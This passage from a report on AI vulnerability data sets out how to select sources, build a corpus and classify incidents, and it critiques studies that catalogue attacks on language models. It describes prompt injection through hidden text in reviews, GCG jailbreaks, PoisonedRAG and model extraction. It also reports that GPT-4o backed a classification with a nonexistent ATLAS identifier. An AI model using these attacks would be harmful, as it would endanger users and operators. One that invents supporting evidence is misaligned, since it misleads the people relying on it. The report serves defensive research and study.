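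The causes of the growth seem to have changed during the year. Gamblin attributes the unexpected increase in the first four months almost entirely to two CNAs. GitHub published 4,313 records, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it was assigning CVE identifiers to old advisories that had only GitHub's own numbers. VulnCheck went from 26 to 837 by giving identifiers to flaws that no other CNA had claimed. Together they added 4,339 records, about the same as the net increase in Epoch AI's figures for all CNAs. Much of this increase came from better cataloguing of known flaws, so a study of trends should use the original advisory's date where available.

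Cataloguing probably can't explain the later increase. Gamblin's revised forecast for the whole year was 65,632 records, and Epoch AI's total passed that in September. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. This is an informed estimate, not a count, and it comes from a company that sells vulnerability data. By 9 November, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with only 442 of the year's CVEs, about 0.5 per cent, although many other researchers and companies also use AI to search for flaws.

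AI tools mostly find flaws in ordinary software, so their findings can lower the share of vulnerability records that concern AI systems. If a team finds 500 AI-related records among 50,000 in one year and 1,000 among 110,000 in the next, the number has doubled but the share has fallen from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. The lower share would not mean that AI systems had become safer.

### What the National Vulnerability Database no longer adds

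Researchers have long used the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to fill in what CVE records leave out. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that analysts read a record's references and search the web for more information. They then add a weakness type, a standard list of affected products and, where needed, a severity score. They also label the references by type. NIST calls this work enrichment.

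On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every record. Submissions had grown by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and analysts could not keep up even after enriching nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. They now give priority to three groups:

- flaws in KEV, which NIST aims to enrich within one business day of their addition to the catalogue
- flaws in software used within the US federal government
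- flaws in "critical software" as defined by Executive Order 14028

The NVD still lists other records, but labels them "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST also moved its backlog of records published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. That backlog began in early 2024, so some records lacked enrichment even before the new policy. Anyone can ask NIST by email to enrich a particular record.

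Severity scores are the smaller part of the loss, because CNAs usually supply their own. In Epoch AI's table, 6,452 of the records published from January to November 2026, about 6 per cent, had no usable score from a CNA or another contributor to the CVE list. Missing product names and weakness types can do more damage to a search. Suppose an AI library has 40 flaws in 2023 and 40 in 2026, and NIST adds the library's standard name to all 40 records from 2023 but only 10 from 2026. A search for that name would falsely show a fall of 75 per cent. It is safer to search the descriptions and affected-product fields of the original CVE records and use the NVD only for additional details.

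It is not obvious which AI libraries belong to the priority groups. A library qualifies through KEV only after attackers have exploited a flaw in it. Federal agencies probably use the most popular libraries, but outsiders often can't tell whether they use a particular one. The definition of critical software includes programs with direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources, and programs designed to run with elevated privileges. Ray, the program attacked in the ShadowRay campaign, distributes jobs across many machines and seems to qualify. A small library that connects a chatbot to a document store probably doesn't, although a prompt injection could get in through it.

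A general-purpose library for training models might or might not count as critical software. It uses computing resources directly, but reading the definition that broadly would make much ordinary software critical. Instead of guessing, a team can sample recent NVD records for each library and count how many NIST has enriched. If NIST has enriched 45 of 50 records for one library and 5 of 50 for another, the team can't use the NVD to compare them.

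NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has provided one. The two scores often differed. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 07/08/2026* (2026) compares NIST's ratings with those of VulDB, a large CNA, on 320 values from 40 records. They agreed on 227, or 70.9 per cent. For one flaw, VulDB rated the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, while NIST rated all three as high because it found nothing that would limit the damage. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 06/02/2026* (2026) found agreement on 281 of 320 values, or 87.8 per cent. Without a second score, a team may mistake one CNA's habit of giving lower ratings for a real difference between products.

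NIST regards the April policy as a way to stabilise the database while it develops something better. On 12 August it published a request for advice with 30 questions, and it accepted answers until 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). NIST asks whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are still sufficient (ANSI, 2026, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*). NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* also covers how to distribute vulnerability information and what the NVD should become. One response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposes four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system.

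Meanwhile, NIST has been building an AI tool called V-etalon to help with enrichment. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), held in September, was to present early results from an AI agent workflow at the NVD. CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes another approach, a pilot in which selected suppliers add information to published records about how a flaw affects their own products. This could be especially useful for AI libraries that many products include. If either approach spreads, researchers will need to note who or what filled in each field, since an analyst, a supplier and an AI agent may make different mistakes.

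### Advisories and threat reports

A vendor's advisory is often the best source for affected versions and remedies, but the vendor decides whether to publish it and how much to admit. National agencies also issue advisories and bulletins. Some contain original investigations, while others largely repeat CVE descriptions and so add no independent evidence.

Security companies' threat reports can include attacks that have no CVE record. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce findings by the company ReversingLabs, which identified malicious files on the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face and published digital fingerprints that let others recognise them. A CVE record would normally describe the software that loads such a file unsafely, not every malicious file. But companies choose which cases to publish, often sell protection against the threats they describe, and rarely release the data behind their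 totals.

Their definitions also vary. Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026. Zero Day Clock counted 674 for the same months, but it includes flaws of any age that one of several catalogues first listed as exploited in that period. Neither figure is specific to AI.

| Source | Who submits | Who edits | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
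| AI Incident Database | Anyone, mostly from public reports | Its own editors | Attacks without publicity; technical causes |
| AIAAIC and the OECD monitor | Public contributors; software that gathers news | AIAAIC's editors; largely automated at the OECD | Much the same attacks |
| AVID | Volunteers | The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | Most flaws, especially since 2023 |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE and outside contributors | MITRE | How common each technique is |
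| CVE | Finders and vendors | CNAs | Privately built systems; most jailbreaks |
| NVD | Takes its records from CVE | NIST | Product names and types outside the priority groups |
| GitHub advisories and OSV | Maintainers and researchers | GitHub and other advisory databases | Closed, hosted services |
| KEV | CISA, from evidence of attacks | CISA | Exploited flaws without a CVE identifier |
| Vendors' and agencies' advisories | The vendor or agency | The same organisation | Flaws it does not acknowledge |
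| Threat reports | The company's investigators | The same company | Attacks on organisations it does not observe |

### What vendors keep out of public view

Many findings never reach these sources because the vendor has no way to receive them or refuses to consider them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They took the vendors from the market analyst Gartner's product lists in nine AI-related categories. They searched company websites, bug bounty platforms and standard security-contact files for each vendor's disclosure policy, which explains what researchers may report and how.

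The study found no public reporting channel at 96 vendors, or 36 per cent. Another 40 per cent ran a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports, and 16 per cent accepted reports without paying. The rest offered only a contact address. Some bounty programmes were open only to invited researchers, so outsiders couldn't see what they covered.

Only 48 vendors, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and coded them by theme. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, which indicates strong agreement after correcting for chance. The team also counted how often policies accepted or excluded particular types of problem.

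| Type of problem | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented answers) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors readily accept reports of problems that expose customers' data or the vendors' own intellectual property, but they are much less willing to accept reports about what a model says. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven regarded the behaviour as expected. Google explained in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing it completely may be infeasible. Other vendors excluded problems that they could not reproduce reliably or could not patch. These are understandable reasons for not paying a bounty, but together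 they exclude whole categories of AI failure from vendors' normal process.

The gap also varies by industry. Only 8 per cent of companies that provide models had no reporting channel, compared with 68 per cent of those selling data science and machine-learning platforms. Piao and colleagues suggest that such platforms may be harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot. That may often be true, but ShadowRay shows that attackers do reach AI infrastructure. A low number of advisories from these companies could mean that researchers had nowhere to send their findings.

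The study compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved 47 of the vendors. Most of these incidents concerned unsafe content, whereas vendors and academic researchers focused on technical attacks. A team that uses only vendors' advisories would therefore get a very different view of the threats from one that uses only incidents.

Only 11 policies mentioned jailbreaking, so the 27 per cent acceptance rate could change considerably with a few more. The sample also leaves out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website. A policy shows what a vendor will consider, not what it will publish, so an accepted report may stay private. A finding that a policy excludes is less likely to have an advisory, but the researcher may still describe it in a blog post or paper.

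Some projects are handling more security reports in public. Since 26 October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only through GitHub's public issue tracker. Cornelißen reports that over 90 per cent of the submissions in recent years fell below high severity. If AI projects do the same, their issue trackers could contain many flaws that never receive an advisory.

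### Choosing sources whose gaps differ

A team should start with the threats in its scope and ask who would notice each one and where that person could report it. The table below does this for five threats. The entries are judgements based on the sources' rules, and a team would need to revise them for its own scope.

| Threat | CVE and GitHub | Incident databases | Threat reports | Research papers |
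|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library that loads model files unsafely | Likely | Only after publicised harm | If attackers use it | Sometimes |
| Hidden text that makes a private chatbot leak data | Unlikely | If the press covers it | If investigators publish | The method, rarely the victim |
| Jailbreak that yields only text | Unlikely | If someone alleges harm | Sometimes | Likely |
| Malicious model on a public site | The unsafe loader only | Unlikely | Likely | Sometimes |
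| Copying a commercial model by querying it | Unlikely | Rarely | If the vendor discloses it | Likely |

The selection can then proceed in five steps:

1. Group sources that copy from one another. CVE, the NVD, GitHub advisories and OSV overlap so heavily that they should usually count as one group. The three incident databases form another.
2. For each threat, look for at least two groups that could plausibly contain it. For the malicious model, threat reports and research papers would be a better pair than CVE and the NVD.
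3. Prefer pairs that depend on different people. An incident database needs a journalist or victim to speak publicly, while a GitHub advisory needs a maintainer or researcher to describe a flaw. The same event is less likely to escape both.
4. List the threats that have only one group or none. The study should describe these as poorly covered, because a low count says little about how often they occur.
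5. Test the selection on cases from outside it, such as attacks described in conference talks. If it contains 12 of 20 known cases and all 8 missing ones involve hosted services, the team needs another source for hosted services, not more CVE records.

The third step matters even more if the team wants to estimate how many events all its sources missed. A simple method, borrowed from counting wild animals, estimates the total number of events by multiplying the sizes of two lists and dividing by their overlap. If one list has 60 incidents, another has 40 and 12 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200. This assumes that appearing in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear in the other. If both lists rely on the same newspapers, the overlap might be 30, and the estimate would fall to 80 even if 200 incidents had happened.

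## Collecting records and extracting threats from them

Once a team has chosen its sources, it has to build a corpus from them. It writes search terms, fixes a cut-off date, saves a snapshot, removes duplicates, screens the rest against its inclusion rule, extracts the same fields from every record and logs what it excluded. None of this is difficult, but carelessness in these steps has led a published study to count a defence as an attack and, apparently, one experiment as two incidents.

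### From search terms to a corpus

Suppose a team wants to collect security flaws in AI software that were disclosed in 2025. Before looking at any results, it writes down its search terms and whether it will search only titles or full descriptions. If it adjusted the terms as it went, it would tend to add words that bring up cases it already knew, and nobody could repeat the search.

The cut-off date stops the corpus from growing while the team writes. Without one, the team could add an attack that makes headlines in the final week but miss less publicized ones from the same week. The team also has to specify which date the cut-off applies to, since a flaw found in 2024 may have an advisory from 2025 and a CVE record from 2026.

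On the cut-off date, the team downloads the records, notes the database's version and keeps the copy, because online catalogues change quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives 33 case studies for the September 2025 version, and insidejob's *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an independent guide, counts 42 for February 2026. To check a claim that ATLAS lacks some threat, a reader needs to know which version it refers to.

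The next step is to handle duplicates. Records that share an identifier are easy to merge, but a research report and a news story about the same experiment may have titles with no words in common. The team should link such records and keep both, because one may list the software version and the other the victim.

Screening means applying the inclusion rule to each remaining record. Two people should screen the same sample separately before dividing up the rest. Otherwise they tend to apply the rule differently over time, excluding records they would have included earlier.

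The team then fills in the same fields for every record: source, date, product and version, flaw, route of attack, effect, and whether anyone has used the attack outside a laboratory. It should write "not stated" where a record doesn't give the information, since a blank could also mean the reader forgot to look. The most useful field is the passage that supports each answer, which lets a reviewer check an entry in seconds.

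The log of exclusions gives a reason for every record the team dropped. For the invented study it might add up like this:

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 1,400 |
| Duplicates merged | −350 |
| Not about an AI system | −500 |
| No effect on security | −190 |
| Outside the dates | −80 |
| Too little detail to judge | −40 |
| Kept | 240 |

A critic who thinks the team defined security too narrowly can use the log to recheck the 190 records under a different rule. Without the log, the critic would have to start again from the 1,400 records and could not tell whether the team had dropped inconvenient cases.

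### Searching for "AI"

"AI" is a poor search term because the letters also occur in words such as "email", "failure" and "available". Restricting the search to whole words helps, but it still returns web addresses and Adobe Illustrator files ending in .ai, as well as website plugins with "AI" in their names whose flaws are ordinary web bugs.

It also misses many relevant records. Records for TensorFlow, a widely used library, tend to describe it as a platform for machine learning. The CVE record for the Ray flaw that attackers used in the ShadowRay campaign describes running code through the job submission interface and doesn't mention AI.

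A team can measure a search's errors by calculating its precision and recall. Suppose 200 of 10,000 records concern AI systems. A search for "AI" returns 300 records, 120 of them relevant, so its precision is 120 ÷ 300, or 40 per cent, and its recall is 120 ÷ 200, or 60 per cent. When the team adds "machine learning", "language model" and the names of thirty libraries, the search returns 450 records, 180 of them relevant. Precision stays at 40 per cent, but recall rises to 90 per cent. The extra screening is worthwhile, because screening can remove irrelevant records but cannot recover missing ones.

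In practice nobody knows that the true number is 200, but the team can estimate it by reading a random sample of the records that the search did not return. If the team reads 500 of the other 9,550 and finds one about an AI system, the search probably missed about 19. An estimate based on one record is very rough, but better than assuming that the search found everything.

### The UK study's two reviews

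The 2024 study for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology followed PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses), a standard for reporting literature reviews. PRISMA's best-known part is a diagram of how many records a team found, screened, excluded and kept, much like the table above. The standard makes a search easier to inspect, but a team can still produce a good diagram from badly chosen search terms.

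The researchers ran two reviews, one of government and industry reports and one of peer-reviewed papers. They included nothing published after 10 February 2024 and set no earliest date. They considered only English-language sources and checked whether a newer version had replaced a source when judging its eligibility. They list the search terms "Artificial Intelligence", "AI", "Risk", "Cyber" and "Security". None of these appears in the title of *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, a well-known 2016 paper on model extraction, although a full-text search might still have found it.

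To catch mistakes, each review's researchers checked the other's searches, screening and selected sources, then discussed gaps and overlaps. This is a sensible check on judgement but a weaker one on coverage, because both reviews used the same search terms and would tend to miss the same things. The study does not report how often the two groups agreed.

The researchers identified 72 risk assessments and 28 publications by governments or industry organisations. They also collected 23 case studies and interviewed two experts and five of Grant Thornton's clients, from insurance, banking and the media. The interviews revealed what a literature search could not, which is that some of the organisations did not know they were using AI or what risks came with it, while others knew the risks but had nobody who could assess them. However, five clients of one consultancy do not represent British business,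 and the researchers acknowledge that some interviewees lacked the detailed knowledge needed to judge vulnerabilities. The 23 case studies include theoretical demonstrations as well as real attacks.

The findings are now mostly of historical interest, since they predate nearly all the AI agents in use today. The method is less dated, but its main limitation is speed. People read everything, which is manageable for a hundred publications but not for several thousand.

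### The Montréal study

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that limit. The Polytechnique Montréal team used a language model to expand a short query into a long search string, which returned 4,820 articles, and randomly sampled 300 of them. GPT-4o then used passages retrieved by the software to extract attack techniques, vulnerabilities and the stages of a system's life that each one affects.

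The search string requires a term from each of three groups. The third group lists older attacks, such as data poisoning and model inversion, but seems to have no term for prompt injection or jailbreaking. The search could therefore exclude a paper solely about prompt injection before sampling.

Another problem is that the sample could miss rare threats. The researchers justify 300 articles by a 99 per cent confidence level and a 7.5 per cent margin of error. This is about right for estimating a percentage, such as the share of articles that discuss poisoning, but the aim was to list the threats that exist. If only 5 of the 4,820 articles describe a particular attack, a random sample of 300 has nearly a three-in-four chance of containing none of them.

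The articles yielded 55 techniques. The researchers added 26 case studies from ATLAS and 12 incidents from the AI Incident Database, for a total of 93 "threats". Preparing the attack, for example by crafting hostile inputs, was the most common tactic, with 30 occurrences. Separately, they searched the public issue trackers of machine-learning projects for words such as "attack" and "vuln", and kept only issues that contained a valid CVE identifier. This left 834 CVEs in 86 repositories. Denial of service, which makes a system crash or stop responding, was the most common type.

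Requiring a CVE identifier made the records easy to verify, but it also removed most flaws specific to AI. The remaining records mostly concerned ordinary software. TensorFlow was the component most often responsible, followed by the Linux kernel and Vim, a text editor. The repository with the most reported vulnerabilities was a collection of Python tutorials. These results reflect which projects discuss CVEs in public more than which AI systems attackers can break into.

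### Errors that a check would have caught

The paper contains mistakes that matter to anyone reusing its figures. Its introduction lists convolutional neural networks, which are best known for recognising images, among the most targeted models and gives GPT-2 as an example. GPT-2 generates text and is a Transformer, which is how the paper's own results classify it. The results list 16 attacks on Transformers in a table and 14 in the text. The table's rows add up to 60, but its percentages are based on a total of 63.

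The number of repositories also varies. The abstract gives 854. The methods section divides these into 845 from GitHub and 11 from a Python database, which add up to 856. It later gives 834 as the number retained from GitHub, which makes 845 with the other 11. Keeping a log of exclusions would have exposed the discrepancy.

The incidents have more serious problems. A search for words like "attack" returned 254 results from the AI Incident Database, and Foundjem and colleagues reduced these to 12. One is the DAO hack, a 2016 theft of cryptocurrency through a flaw in a program on the Ethereum network, which involved no machine-learning model. Another concerns poachers who got past a game park's security and killed four rhinos. A third is the title of an academic paper, and two more appear to be a research report and a news story about the same experiment on a Tesla, even though the team had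 removed duplicates.

The study also treats each of the 14 papers it started its search from as an attack that ATLAS had not documented. One introduced Parseval networks, which the study elsewhere describes as a way to make models more robust. Another introduced generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images and other data. A reviewer who read the abstracts and included only attacks would have excluded both papers.

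Some errors may come from the language models. The paper gives three incompatible descriptions of CVE-2024-3099, as a flaw in how a web server separates requests, a way to register two models under the same name, and a way to get past a filter by swapping synonyms. Checking the CVE record would settle this. In a worked example, GPT-4o supports its classification of the same flaw by stating that technique "IMP-T1645" exists in ATLAS. ATLAS identifiers have a different format. The one for model extraction is AML.T0024.002, according to the copy of the ATLAS entry in MITRE D3FEND's *Extract AI Model*. The model apparently treated a nonexistent entry as confirmation, and the log of its reasoning made the classification look better supported than it was.

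Two security professionals checked the labels for where each flaw occurs, and the researchers measured the accuracy of their CVE classifications on 200 records. Neither test covers the extraction of techniques from articles, for which the paper gives no precision or recall. The 55 techniques extracted this way are the largest part of the headline total and have the least evidence behind them.

### Whether ATLAS has the claimed gaps

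According to its abstract, the study found threats "beyond current ATLAS coverage", including the theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces, the leakage of memorised training data, and a method that improves an attack by repeatedly asking a model to compare two attempts.

ATLAS grades its entry for model extraction "Realized", according to insidejob's *Extract AI Model*, which means that someone has observed the technique in real attacks. ATLAS introduced these grades in September 2025 to separate techniques seen in real attacks from ones that have worked only in research.

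The second is also covered, though less exactly. MITRE D3FEND's *Invert AI Model* reproduces an entry on reconstructing training data from a model's confidence scores. A language model may instead repeat a document it has memorised, which doesn't involve scores. But the parent entry, in MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, covers both, since it concerns any private information about training data that leaks through a model's interface.

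The third may be missing from ATLAS as a named method, but it is one way of crafting a hostile input, which ATLAS covers with a general technique. Whether it needs its own entry depends on how specific the entries should be.

At least one of these techniques was already in ATLAS when the study was done. The study's own table of "new" threats labels the thefts with ATLAS's name for model extraction. The study mostly found new examples of known techniques, which could be useful as case studies but don't show that ATLAS had overlooked a type of attack.

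The count of missing examples was also out of date, because the study used 26 ATLAS case studies and ATLAS had 33 three months before the paper appeared in December 2025. The catalogue has since grown considerably. MITRE's *secure ai v2 release* (2026) reports that one project alone contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, with a focus on agents and language models. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* dates the latest release to 27 May 2026. A researcher who wants to claim that something is missing from ATLAS today should search that release or a later one, by description as well as by name.

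### 932 papers and 507 attack types

The most careful of the three studies is *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks. It uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract every named attack that works on a model already in use from 932 preprints on attacks against language models, taken from a database kept by Promptfoo. For each attack, Gemini recorded a name, a description, an example, the original source and whether the paper had introduced it.

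The researchers put much of their work into the exclusion rules, which they published in full. They instructed the model to ignore defences, measures of success, attacks on training, umbrella terms such as "adversarial attacks", and components that are not attacks in themselves, such as a cipher. The rule about defences would have kept Parseval networks out of the Montréal study.

The fields were not quite uniform, however, because the team used shorter instructions when the full ones timed out or produced a truncated answer. The shorter version asked for brief descriptions and minimal detail on attacks from earlier work. Long papers seem most likely to have needed it, and surveys of many attacks tend to be long.

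The model found 6,366 mentions of attacks in 863 papers, and nothing within scope in the other 69. Merging different names for the same attack reduced the mentions to 2,521 groups. For example, GCG appeared under 29 names. This attack searches for a string of odd characters that makes a model stop refusing requests. The researchers wrote rules for over 50 clusters of names by hand, partly to keep GCG from being merged into a general label such as "gradient-based". Without merging, a count of names would have greatly overstated the number of distinct attacks.

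The researchers then arranged the groups in a taxonomy with 507 entries. They wrote 106 of the entries themselves, for attacks that no paper in the corpus mentioned, such as instructions hidden in a calendar invitation. Of the 507 entries, 77 are methods for generating attacks rather than types of attack.

To check the extraction, an expert read 13 of the papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to understand. The model had extracted 76 of these and no false ones, a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 89.4 per cent. If recall were the same across the whole corpus, the model would have missed about 750 mentions.

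The true recall may be lower. With only 85 attacks, the uncertainty range is about 81 to 94 per cent, even before allowing for the attacks coming from just 13 papers. For eight of those papers, the expert saw the model's output before looking for omissions, which could have made them easier to miss.

All nine missed attacks were lesser-known. Iyer and colleagues think that language models recognise famous attacks more readily. There may be a simpler explanation for one of the missed attacks, PoisonedRAG, which plants text in the documents that a chatbot retrieves, much like the kettle review. The instructions told the model to skip data poisoning, and the name alone may have led it to apply that rule. Either way, such errors are dangerous for a study of new threats, because the model is most likely to omit the attacks that readers most need to hear about.

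The corpus also has gaps. Promptfoo does not publish its criteria for including papers. When the researchers compared the corpus with an independent survey, they found only 8 of the survey's 26 relevant attack papers in it, although other papers in the corpus mentioned the techniques from the missing 18. The final period, the first half of 2026, can cover little more than three months of papers, because the team says it consulted the database on 10 April.

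### What the benchmarks cover

Iyer and colleagues used the taxonomy to check which attacks the standard language model benchmarks cover. They drew a grid of four targets, such as stealing information or disrupting a service, and six techniques, such as disguising a request or planting instructions in outside data. Three benchmarks, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, and three more add none. No benchmark includes attacks that disrupt a service, although one published attack made models generate up to 46 times as much text as they needed, at the operator's expense.

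The 25 per cent figure is a share of cells, not of attacks. The six cells contain about 80 per cent of the entries in the taxonomy, because researchers have published most about the attacks that benchmarks already test. Cells are arguably the better unit for finding blind spots.

The paper says that the three benchmarks have no cells in common, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two. Its grid also marks one of those cells, stealing information through instructions planted in outside data, as empty in the literature. InjecAgent alone has 544 test cases for it, and the leak from the shop's chatbot would belong there too. The cell must be empty because of how the team collected or sorted attacks, not because of a gap in the research.

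### Papers, incidents and advisories

The three studies differ on which threats are most common, largely because they use different kinds of documents. An entry in an incident database requires a reported harm, and an advisory requires a product with an identifiable flaw. A researcher can publish an attack that is new and works in an experiment, even if it needs access that few criminals have.

CVEs and papers can give very different results, as denial of service shows. It was the most frequent type among the CVEs in the Montréal study. In the papers that Iyer and colleagues collected, disrupting a service accounts for only 27 of the 507 entries in the grid, while getting past a model's safety training accounts for 377. These results don't contradict each other, because the term covers two different problems. The CVEs mostly concern programs that crash on malformed input, while the papers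 concern attacks that make models reason endlessly.

This is also why the Montréal study's total of 93 means little. It adds events to techniques, even though one technique can appear in twenty case studies and one case study can involve six techniques.

Suppose papers describe 10 techniques, ATLAS has 6 case studies that use 4 of them, and an incident database has 5 events, 3 of which are also in ATLAS. Adding these gives 21 "threats", but the evidence covers 10 techniques and 8 separate events, and at least 4 of the techniques appear in a case study. A team can keep this information by giving each technique one row, with separate columns for the papers that demonstrate it, the events in which someone used it, and the advisories for products vulnerable to it. The table then distinguishes a technique with thirty papers and no events from one with a single paper and nine events, whereas a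 combined total would give the first three times the score of the second.

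## Classifying the records and measuring agreement

A table with one row per technique is useful only if the people who fill it in, known as coders, give similar records the same labels. They often don't, partly because "What kind of attack was this?" combines four questions: which component failed, what type of weakness it had, how the attacker reached it, and what harm followed.

For the shop's chatbot, the vulnerable component is the software that builds the model's input, the weakness is that it mixes instructions with data, the attack arrives through a product review, and the harm is the leak of a customer's details. Any of these can change without the others. For example, the review could have exploited the same weakness to make the chatbot recommend a fraudulent repair service, which would be a different harm.

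Popular lists tend to mix the questions. In OWASP's Top 10 for language model applications, "prompt injection" mostly describes how an attacker gets in, "sensitive information disclosure" describes a harm, and "supply chain" describes where a faulty part came from. The kettle review fits the first two equally well. If coders may choose only one label each, two of them can agree on every fact and still choose different labels.

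*SoK* (May, Krüger and Leich) classifies 240 incidents from four AI incident databases by domain, technology, purpose, consequences and harm, among other things. It also labels each incident as misuse or misbehaviour. These labels separate a malicious deepfake from a factory robot's accident, but hijacking a chatbot and asking one to write attack scripts both count as misuse. The scheme can show where harm occurs, but it has no field for the type of weakness or the attacker's route, so it can't show which threat vectors cause the harm.

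### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. One step in the long attack involved an AI tool, which makes the case a good test of a classification scheme.

*Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (Markovic, 2026) follows the steps in Binance's incident report. In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems went looking for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. The security team noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned his role and his colleagues' names. In September, they offered another engineer a fake job and asked him to download some code as a test. He used a company computer, and its security software did not detect the malware.

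On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. One belonged to the engineer they had targeted in June and held a token that gave permission to deploy software containers. Nine days later they deployed their own container, got into the service that signs wallet transactions, and gave a program they controlled partial power over a Binance wallet.

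It's easier to classify these steps separately than to choose one label for the whole theft.

| Step | Component | Weakness | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer's computer | Untrusted software could run | Tampered copy of Homebrew | Names and roles of wallet staff |
| September | A second engineer's computer | Untrusted software could run, undetected | Fake job test | Control of the computer |
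| 20 October | Internal AI tool | Not stated | The second engineer's computer | Control of two more computers |
| 29 October | Deployment system and signing service | A usable token on a laptop; the rest not stated | Stolen credentials, malicious container | The theft |

The missing weakness in the third row matters most for a study of AI vulnerabilities. The attackers might have planted hidden instructions for the tool to follow (prompt injection), used an employee's login (an ordinary access failure), or exploited permissions that were broader than the tool needed (what OWASP calls excessive agency). Markovic doesn't say which it was, so a coder shouldn't guess, however common prompt injection may be.

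Two careful coders could also disagree about whether this was an AI security incident. One might include it because the attackers compromised an AI tool and used it to spread. The other might call it an ordinary intrusion, especially if the tool worked as designed for someone with a stolen login. A written rule can settle this, for example by including any attack that used an AI system as a step and recording separately whether the attack depended on that system. It is unknown whether this attack depended on the AI tool, since attackers who already controlled an engineer's computer may have had other ways to reach his colleagues.

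Keyword searches can misclassify the June step. The engineer was only looking for the AI coding tool, and nothing suggests that the tool had a flaw. Someone classifying the record by counting mentions of AI would find two AI tools, but the attackers took over only one.

Coders could also disagree about the harm. Binance (2026) put the assets affected at $6.34 billion, of which partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, and promised to absorb the loss itself. One coder might record customers as the harmed party and $6.34 billion as the loss, while another might record the company and the remaining $3.5 billion. Both figures cover the whole incident, so if coders attributed either one to the AI tool, this record would dominate any total of losses from AI vulnerabilities.

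Some disagreements come from reading different documents. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop but no AI tool, so a coder working from that day's snapshot would have been right to leave the case out. Accounts of the later report also differ. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft*, quotes the company's reference to compromised AI tooling but doesn't mention the tooling when describing the spread to the two other machines. Coders need to work from the same documents and record which ones they used before anyone can interpret their disagreements.

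### The AI security incident taxonomy

A standard form can help because everyone answers the same questions. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for AI security incidents, which its ten authors have continued to revise. They come from universities, non-profits, Germany's federal security office, and companies including Microsoft and IBM. Several of them also wrote *Position*, which called adapting existing processes doomed.

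The form records vulnerabilities and incidents separately and links them, because one vulnerability can cause several incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. It has 17 fields for a vulnerability and 18 for an incident.

| Part | What the fields record |
|---|---|
| Both | Identifier, reporter, organisation, date, links between vulnerabilities and incidents, comments |
| Vulnerability | Model type, version and specification; intended use; origins of the data, model weights and code; hardware; system prompt; attack method; whether the attack targeted only the model |
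| Circumstances of the incident | Physical setting; stage in the system's life; actual use; who had access to what; security and fail-safe measures; evidence of intent |
| Consequences of the incident | Rules broken; harm; effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability; whether other systems may be affected |

Bieringer and her or his fellow designers began with a wish list.

In mid-2024 the form's designers held calls of 30 to 60 minutes with twelve experienced specialists and asked what a report should contain. Half of the experts wanted the type of model, and half wanted evidence of the attacker's intent, which distinguishes an attack from a malfunction. A quarter wanted existing security measures, and a quarter wanted an assessment of whether the problem could affect other systems. The fields for hardware and the system prompt were each suggested by one expert. Early reviewers found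 the form bureaucratic and said that reporters might not have, or want to share, some of the information, so the designers allow organisations to drop any question.

The form handles component, route and harm fairly well, but it has no separate field for the type of weakness. The nearest field is for the attack method, so a coder could describe what the attackers did in the Binance theft without recording what was wrong with the AI tool. The form also doesn't yet cover AI agents or systems with several AI components, although Bieringer and colleagues are working on an extension and collecting comments from another 20 experts.

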